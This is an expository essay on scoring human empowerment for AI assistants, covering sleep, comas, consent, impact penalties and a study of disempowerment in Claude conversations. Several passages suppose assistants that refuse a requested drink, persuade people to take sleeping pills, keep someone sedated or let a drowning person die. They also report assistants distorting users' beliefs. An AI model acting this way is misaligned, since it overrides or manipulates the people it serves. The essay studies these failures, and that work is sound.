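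The formula for long-term power also makes an assistant more cautious about surgery. Cumulative empowerment accepted an operation that raised a patient from 4 bits to 5 as long as the risk of death was below 20%. Suppose ξ, η and ρ are all 1, death scores zero and the hours under anesthesia are too few to matter. The operation is then worthwhile only if

(1 − e) × 2⁻⁵ + e × 2⁰ < 2⁻⁴

which holds for a risk e below 3.2%. Many patients might still want a different limit, but the formula no longer treats an extra bit as nearly worth a one-in-five chance of dying.

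### Giving people the means to harm themselves

Both versions of the proposal consider an assistant that could give someone the means to harm themselves. The extra options increase the person's power now, but using them for self-harm would reduce their later power. Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant that cares about the future to provide the means only if it believes the person will very probably not harm themselves. The 2025 version adds that the person must be sufficiently rational. The 2026 version adds that the assistant would be even less willing to provide the means to harm others, because of its aversion to inequality between people. That version presents these expectations as hypotheses, without formal analysis.

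The formulas can make such an assistant cautious. Suppose a car would raise someone's power from 4 bits to 4.5, but the person might immediately use it in a way that kills them. With the same settings as in the surgery example, the assistant would provide the car only if the chance of death were below 1.9%. An assistant that maximized expected empowerment would accept any chance below 11%.

At the edge of the cliff, long-term power can differ between a careful climber and someone who intends to jump, because it depends on what the assistant predicts the person will do. This improves on empowerment, which was the same for both.

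The prediction is difficult for an assistant that doesn't try to learn what anyone wants. It considers how people would behave under each possible goal, but the list of goals contains no information about whether a particular person is in despair. The assistant can treat that person differently only if its world model records signs of a crisis and predicts that people in that condition behave differently. Heitzig and Potham suggest combining their measure with gradual learning about a person's actual goals, which could help the assistant recognize the danger.

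## Retained ability, consent and losses the assistant causes

Even with a discount factor close to 1, a delay formula lowers a person's score a little each time they fall asleep. A designer can remove this loss altogether by changing which losses count. The formula could score the abilities people keep while they sleep, ignore incapacity that people choose, or penalize the assistant only for losses it causes.

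### What a sleeping pianist can still do

A sleeping pianist has the general ability to play the piano but lacks the specific ability to play it while asleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) explains the difference with a trained tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is at the service line with a racquet and ball, because nothing prevents her from serving. Without a racquet and miles from a court, she loses the specific ability but keeps the general one, because she has learned to serve and has often done it. With a short horizon, empowerment measures only specific ability.

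The tennis player's obstacle is outside her, while the pianist's is in her brain. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) discusses a similar case, in which a drunk person temporarily lacks the internal state needed for a handstand but keeps the general ability to do one.

To score general ability, a designer could borrow from Jaster's "success view". In simplified form, it holds that people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to act. The designer would choose some reference situations c, give each a weight w(c), and average the person's empowerment over them:

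G = sum over c of w(c) × E(s with its circumstances changed to c)

When the only reference situation is being awake, sober and free to move, G is the score the person would have if someone woke them now and let them go. The table uses invented scores.

| Person | Empowerment now | Retained ability G |
|---|---|---|
| Awake and free | 10 | 10 |
| Asleep | 0 | 10 |
| Asleep, with a newly broken leg | 0 | 9 |
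| Awake in a locked room | 5 | 10 |
| In a permanent coma, with skills intact | 0 | 10 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 |

Measuring retained ability distinguishes sleep from death without a long horizon or a discount factor. It also gives an assistant a reason to protect a sleeper's leg. Under short-horizon empowerment, the sleeper's score is already zero, so an injury can't lower it.

But an assistant that maximized only G would have no reason to unlock the room. It could even keep a healthy person sedated for years, as long as their muscles and skills did not waste away. Adding locked rooms to the reference situations would not help, because the average does not depend on which situation the person is actually in.

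The designer must also decide which facts the calculation may change. It has to change the sleeper's brain state to wake them, but it must not repair a dead person's body. The original formula gave death a score of zero automatically, but here the designer has to separate sleep from death in advance by listing the permitted changes.

### Where the line falls for a coma

A coma is a hard case for any such list. Vetter and Jaster discuss Betty, who is in a coma and can't raise her arm. Her coma might have damaged the mechanism that turns her attempts into movements, or it might have left the mechanism intact and stopped her from trying. According to the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin, Betty has lost the ability in the first case. In the second, whether people would call her able to raise her arm depends on the context.

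Vetter and Jaster doubt that an intact mechanism is enough to have an ability. They imagine Betty in a coma that prevents all mental states but would let her thoughts follow one another normally if she had any. They argue that, in one important sense, Betty can't add 279 and 315 in her head, because having an ability requires being able to start the action. They do not regard the question as settled.

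Neither condition meets a designer's needs. If an intact mechanism is enough, someone who will never wake gets a full score. If the person must be able to start an action now, every sleeper gets zero except the few who can respond in their sleep.

The chance of recovery is a better guide. If a person has probability r of waking and would then have B bits, their score could be rB. This gives zero for a permanent coma and nearly B for an ordinary night's sleep. But a patient who was certain to wake after 20 years would score as much as someone taking a nap, apart from any decline in B. B probably would decline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think that people need practice to maintain a skill. To count the 20 lost years themselves, the designer would again need a discount factor or a cutoff.

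### Unconscious people in theories of the right to life

Philosophers who write about abortion have faced the same problem. Some base the right to life on something adults have and early fetuses lack, such as the desire to go on living. They then have to explain why it is wrong to kill an adult in dreamless sleep, who doesn't seem to desire anything at that moment.

Michael Tooley argued in 1972 that a right to life requires the capacity to desire one's own continued existence, and therefore a concept of oneself as a continuing subject of experiences. To cover sleepers and people in temporary comas, he added that killing someone who is temporarily unconscious can violate their rights if they would want to live were they conscious. The retained-ability score is likewise calculated as if the person were awake.

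*Why Abortion is Immoral* (Marquis, 1989) argues that killing is wrong because it deprives victims of the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments they would otherwise have had. Marquis imagines being totally unconscious for a month after an accident and then recovering. Killing him during that month would still make him a victim, although he could not think or want anything at the time. On this account, people who are permanently unconscious have no such future to lose.

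Boonin (2003), in *A Defense of Abortion*, takes the opposite side on abortion and argues that the unconscious adult still has a desire to live, which he calls a dispositional desire. DeGrazia (2003), in *Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence*, compares a comatose adult's desire to live to the belief that 2 + 2 = 4, which people hold even when they are not thinking about it.

These accounts give different answers when a coma destroys memory. In *Defending Abortion Philosophically*, Beckwith imagines two comatose men, Bob and Stuart. Bob will wake after nine months with no memories or skills and will have to learn everything again. Stuart will recover his old memories and skills, but this will take exactly as long as Bob takes to relearn his. Beckwith, who opposes abortion, sees no moral difference between the two men. Boonin accepts that a person whose brain had lost all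 its contents would not have the same right to life as other adults. Marquis's account supports Beckwith, because both men have a future to lose. Tooley's seems to support Boonin, because Bob's brain would no longer contain a concept of himself.

The formulas disagree in the same way. A retained-ability score can credit Stuart for skills still stored in his brain, but gives Bob nothing for skills he has yet to learn. A discounted sum gives both men the same score if they regain control on the same schedule, but that score may be very low. A discount factor of 0.999 per hour hardly affects the score for a night's sleep, but leaves only 0.14% of the score at the start of a nine-month coma. Keeping 90% through those nine months would require a factor of about 0.999984, which gives an average horizon of about seven years. Marquis's argument uses no discount, so the month of unconsciousness does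 not make the killing any less wrong.

DeGrazia doubts that desires can explain why killing is wrong. Boonin extends the right to life to infants by asking what they would want if they understood their situation. But death could satisfy many of an infant's desires, such as the desire for hunger or pain to stop. DeGrazia thinks Marquis's argument is stronger when it refers to opportunities, because losing valuable opportunities can harm people who neither know about them nor want them.

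This version is the closest to empowerment, which also counts opportunities whether or not anyone wants them. Unlike empowerment, it counts only "valuable" ones. Marquis accepts that people who are incurably ill, face only pain and despair, and wish to die may lose nothing if someone kills them, while empowerment makes no exception for them.

### Fasting, starving and falling asleep

The economist Amartya Sen contrasts a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both go without food, but the fasting person could eat. If eating and not eating are the only two outcomes, the fasting person has 1 bit of empowerment and the starving person has none.

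London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn Sen's approach into a model. They use his term "functionings" for the things a person may have reason to value being or doing. A person's functionings b depend on the resources x they use, the conditions s of their society, their own characteristics c and the way f in which they use the resources:

b = f(x; s, c)

A person with strong legs can use a two-story house as safe shelter, but the same house may become unsafe as they age. The person's freedom, Q, is the set of all functionings they could have by choosing different resources and different ways of using them.

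On this view, being able to sleep is part of a person's freedom. The option of taking a reliable sleeping pill, like the option of dying, adds slightly to a person's empowerment, so an assistant that hid the pills would lower the score. But a greedy assistant would still object when the person took one.

A person who is fasting can stop at any moment, so they keep their freedom throughout, whereas a person who chooses to go to sleep has little freedom left until morning. Sen's contrast therefore explains why the choice to sleep matters, but not how to score the hours that follow.

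London and Heidari also reject the idea that everything in a person's life can be valued on a single scale. They argue that people are entitled to a basic minimum in each of several areas of life. If sleep were one of those areas, an assistant could not take it away to gain bits elsewhere. However, London and Heidari do not intend their model for automated use, and they expect ethical and technical problems if anyone tries to program it.

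### Excusing incapacity that people choose

One way to use the distinction is to ignore the loss from a period of incapacity if both of these conditions hold:

- The person chose it.
- They can leave it at will, or have arranged for it to end.

A nap with an alarm set meets both conditions, as does an afternoon in a deckchair. The protester tied to a tree also qualifies if friends have agreed to untie them. Suicide does not, because nobody can leave death or arrange an end to it. The rule therefore counts the options lost through suicide but not those lost during sleep. It also counts the options that parents lose when they choose to have a child, because they can't give up parenthood at will and have arranged no end to it.

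The rule has to allow for arrangements made in advance. For example, a patient under anesthesia can't decide to wake up, but has agreed that an anesthetist will stop the drug. The rule excuses even an operation that only relieves pain, which the cumulative calculation ruled out no matter how many hours were included.

The loss the assistant counts depends on the terms of the agreement. Suppose a patient who normally has 4 bits per hour agrees to three hours of anesthesia, but a complication extends the operation to five. If the agreement covers exactly three hours, the assistant counts a loss of 8 bits for the other two, which gives it a reason to press the surgeons to wake the patient before they have finished. The agreement should instead cover the time the operation needs, but then someone has to judge how much time that is.

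Patients who arrive at the hospital unconscious can't choose sedation, so the rule would count it as a loss even if it saved their lives. Hospitals let someone else decide for such patients, and a designer could have the rule accept that person's decision too. The assistant would then follow that person's judgment of what the patient would want.

Drinking causes a different problem, because each drink affects the decision to have the next. Suppose someone decides at seven, while sober, to have three drinks, then orders a fifth at eleven. If every order counts as a choice, the rule excuses all five drinks, including those ordered with poor judgment. If only sober decisions count, it excuses three, and the assistant has a reason to refuse the fourth. Some people would be grateful for the refusal, especially if they had asked for it in advance, while others would be annoyed at not being able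 to change their minds.

The assistant could also ask what the person would want if they were thinking clearly. Boonin uses this idea for people whose actual desires rest on mistakes. In an example that Beckwith quotes, someone wants to drink a glass of water, not knowing it is poisoned. Their "ideal" desire is to leave it alone, because they want to live more than they want to drink. The correction is easy here because the person is wrong about a fact. Someone who wants a fifth glass of wine may know all the relevant facts. The assistant would then have to decide which of their wishes is the mistake, and if it were allowed to do that, it could overrule sober people too.

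The condition that a person can leave is also hard to check. In a case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a man is so averse to red candies that he can't bring himself to take one, although he would succeed if he chose to. A heavy drinker may be unable to leave a bar in the same sense. Channel capacity counts the door as available whether or not the drinker can choose to use it, so it can't show whether the drinker is free to leave.

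An assistant could also seek consent because getting it raises the combined score. Suppose two people keep getting in each other's way in a small kitchen. If one agrees to take a sleeping pill, the other can do more, and the rule doesn't count the sleeper's loss. An assistant that added up their scores would therefore have a reason to persuade one of them to take the pill. To prevent this, the designer has to consider how the assistant influenced the choice.

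### Comparing with what would have happened

A designer can measure how much the assistant changed a person's control, rather than how much control the person has. Impact measures use this approach to discourage an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. They compare the results of the system's actions with a baseline, usually what would have happened if it had done nothing.

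Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind, relative reachability, in 2018. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y. It is 1 if the agent is already at y, and 0 if y is out of reach. If s is the actual state and b is the baseline state, the penalty is

d(s; b) = average over y of max[0, R(b; y) − R(s; y)]

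The maximum with zero means that only losses count.

Alexander Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation, published in 2020, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead of states. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximizes

reward(s, a) − λ × [sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / scale

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the scale adjusts for the size of the Q values. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses.

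Heitzig and Potham point out that both methods measure what the AI agent itself could do, not what people can do. To protect a person, a designer would have to recalculate R or Q for that person's actions. Heitzig and Potham describe their own measure of a person's capability to attain a goal as a hybrid of the two, so it could replace either.

Suppose a person who could reach a shop in one hour falls asleep for eight. With γ = 0.99 per hour, the shop's reachability drops from 0.99 to 0.91. If they would have fallen asleep anyway, the baseline is also 0.91, so ordinary sleep counts as zero loss. An assistant that instead compared the sleeper with the same person an hour earlier would record a loss.

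The comparison works less well in other cases. The table applies the two kinds of penalty directly to the empowerment scores of a person who has 4 bits when awake and none when unconscious or dead.

| What happens | Only losses count | All changes count |
|---|---|---|
| The person falls asleep as usual | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant keeps them awake | 0 | 4 |
| The assistant gives them an anesthetic they asked for | 4 | 4 |
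| A doctor gives them the same anesthetic | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant lets them drown | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant pulls them out of the water | 0 | 4 |

Penalizing all changes would discourage the bedside robot from playing the radio. If only losses were penalized, the robot could play it without penalty, but would have no incentive to do so unless its objective also included raising the owner's score.

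Anesthesia carries a penalty only when the assistant gives it, although the patient's experience is the same whoever does. The assistant therefore has a reason to leave the injection to somebody else. The operation described earlier raised a patient from 4 bits per hour to 5 after three hours of anesthesia. If the assistant adds up the penalties hour by hour and counts only losses, the total is 12 bits, and the later benefit doesn't reduce it. If it counts all changes, the penalty grows by another bit with every hour of better health, so a more successful operation carries a larger penalty.

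A penalty measured against a baseline of doing nothing fails in the opposite way when someone is drowning. Letting the person die carries no penalty. If the penalty counts all changes from that baseline, it also applies to the rescue, so the assistant needs some other reward to make rescuing the person worthwhile.

One might defend this result by saying that a right to life doesn't oblige others to keep a person alive. Boonin supports that claim with a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, which DeGrazia summarizes. You wake up in a hospital, connected to a violinist with a kidney disease who will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Boonin and Thomson argue that you may disconnect yourself. But their argument relies on the great burden of staying connected, and an assistant that can save someone by calling an ambulance bears almost no burden.

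The baseline's starting point also matters. Suppose the assistant rescues the swimmer, and its baseline is the world in which it was inactive from the start and the swimmer died. If every change from the baseline counts, the assistant is penalized for every hour the swimmer stays alive, and could reduce the penalty by letting them drown the next day.

Turner and colleagues' formula avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing from the current state. Once the swimmer is safe, harming them is penalized like any other change. But an assistant that had started a sedative infusion could leave it running without a penalty, because leaving it on would count as doing nothing.

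A designer could compare the assistant's actions with what a competent nurse would have done, instead of with inaction. The assistant would then be held responsible for a patient it failed to save, but not for an anesthetic that the patient needed and had agreed to. This gives more sensible results in all these cases, but it requires the designer to specify a nurse's duties, including when to make a patient unconscious, which is one of the things the score was meant to determine.

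### Disempowerment without loss of capacity

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, define disempowerment without using capacity at all. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that:

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgments are not true to their own values;
- their actions do not fit their values.

Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant could mislead this person about which species live there, press them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, or draft a public comment that fails to express their view. In each case the person could still have written any comment they liked, so their channel capacity would be unchanged.

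Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of these problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows a user's values or what the user did next. The most common severe form, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They also found some evidence of actual harm, including cases where users sent messages Claude had written and later regretted it, often saying "it wasn't me".

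This definition gives better answers than empowerment in several of the cases above. Falling asleep doesn't mislead anyone or make them act against their values, so it isn't disempowering. An operation that a well-informed patient wants isn't either. The drunk person who misremembers which elevator they need keeps a full bit of capacity, but is disempowered by this definition because they have a false belief. Sharma and colleagues also don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS loses a general ability without becoming less able to live by their values.

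The definition could also improve the consent rule. If an assistant persuaded a patient to have an operation by exaggerating the danger of waiting, the patient's agreement would rest on a false belief and would not excuse the loss. Approval alone is a poor test of whether agreement rests on a false belief. In user-submitted feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a larger share of positive ratings than the average conversation.

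To apply the definition, an assistant needs to know what a person values, and empowerment was designed to avoid that requirement. Sharma and colleagues think that people have to discover their own values, so an assistant that decided a person's values for them could itself be disempowering them. The definition also does not produce a number of bits that an assistant could use to compare a night's sleep with an operation.

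It also leaves out most of the harms that information-theoretic empowerment detects. Sharma and colleagues say that a prisoner or a patient with a life-threatening illness can be empowered within their situation, if they understand it and act on their own values. They present this as one dimension of empowerment, chosen partly because privacy limits confined them to single conversations. A broken leg does not by itself distort anyone's beliefs or values, and a dead person has no beliefs to distort. An assistant that tried only to prevent such distortions could succeed by keeping its user permanently asleep.
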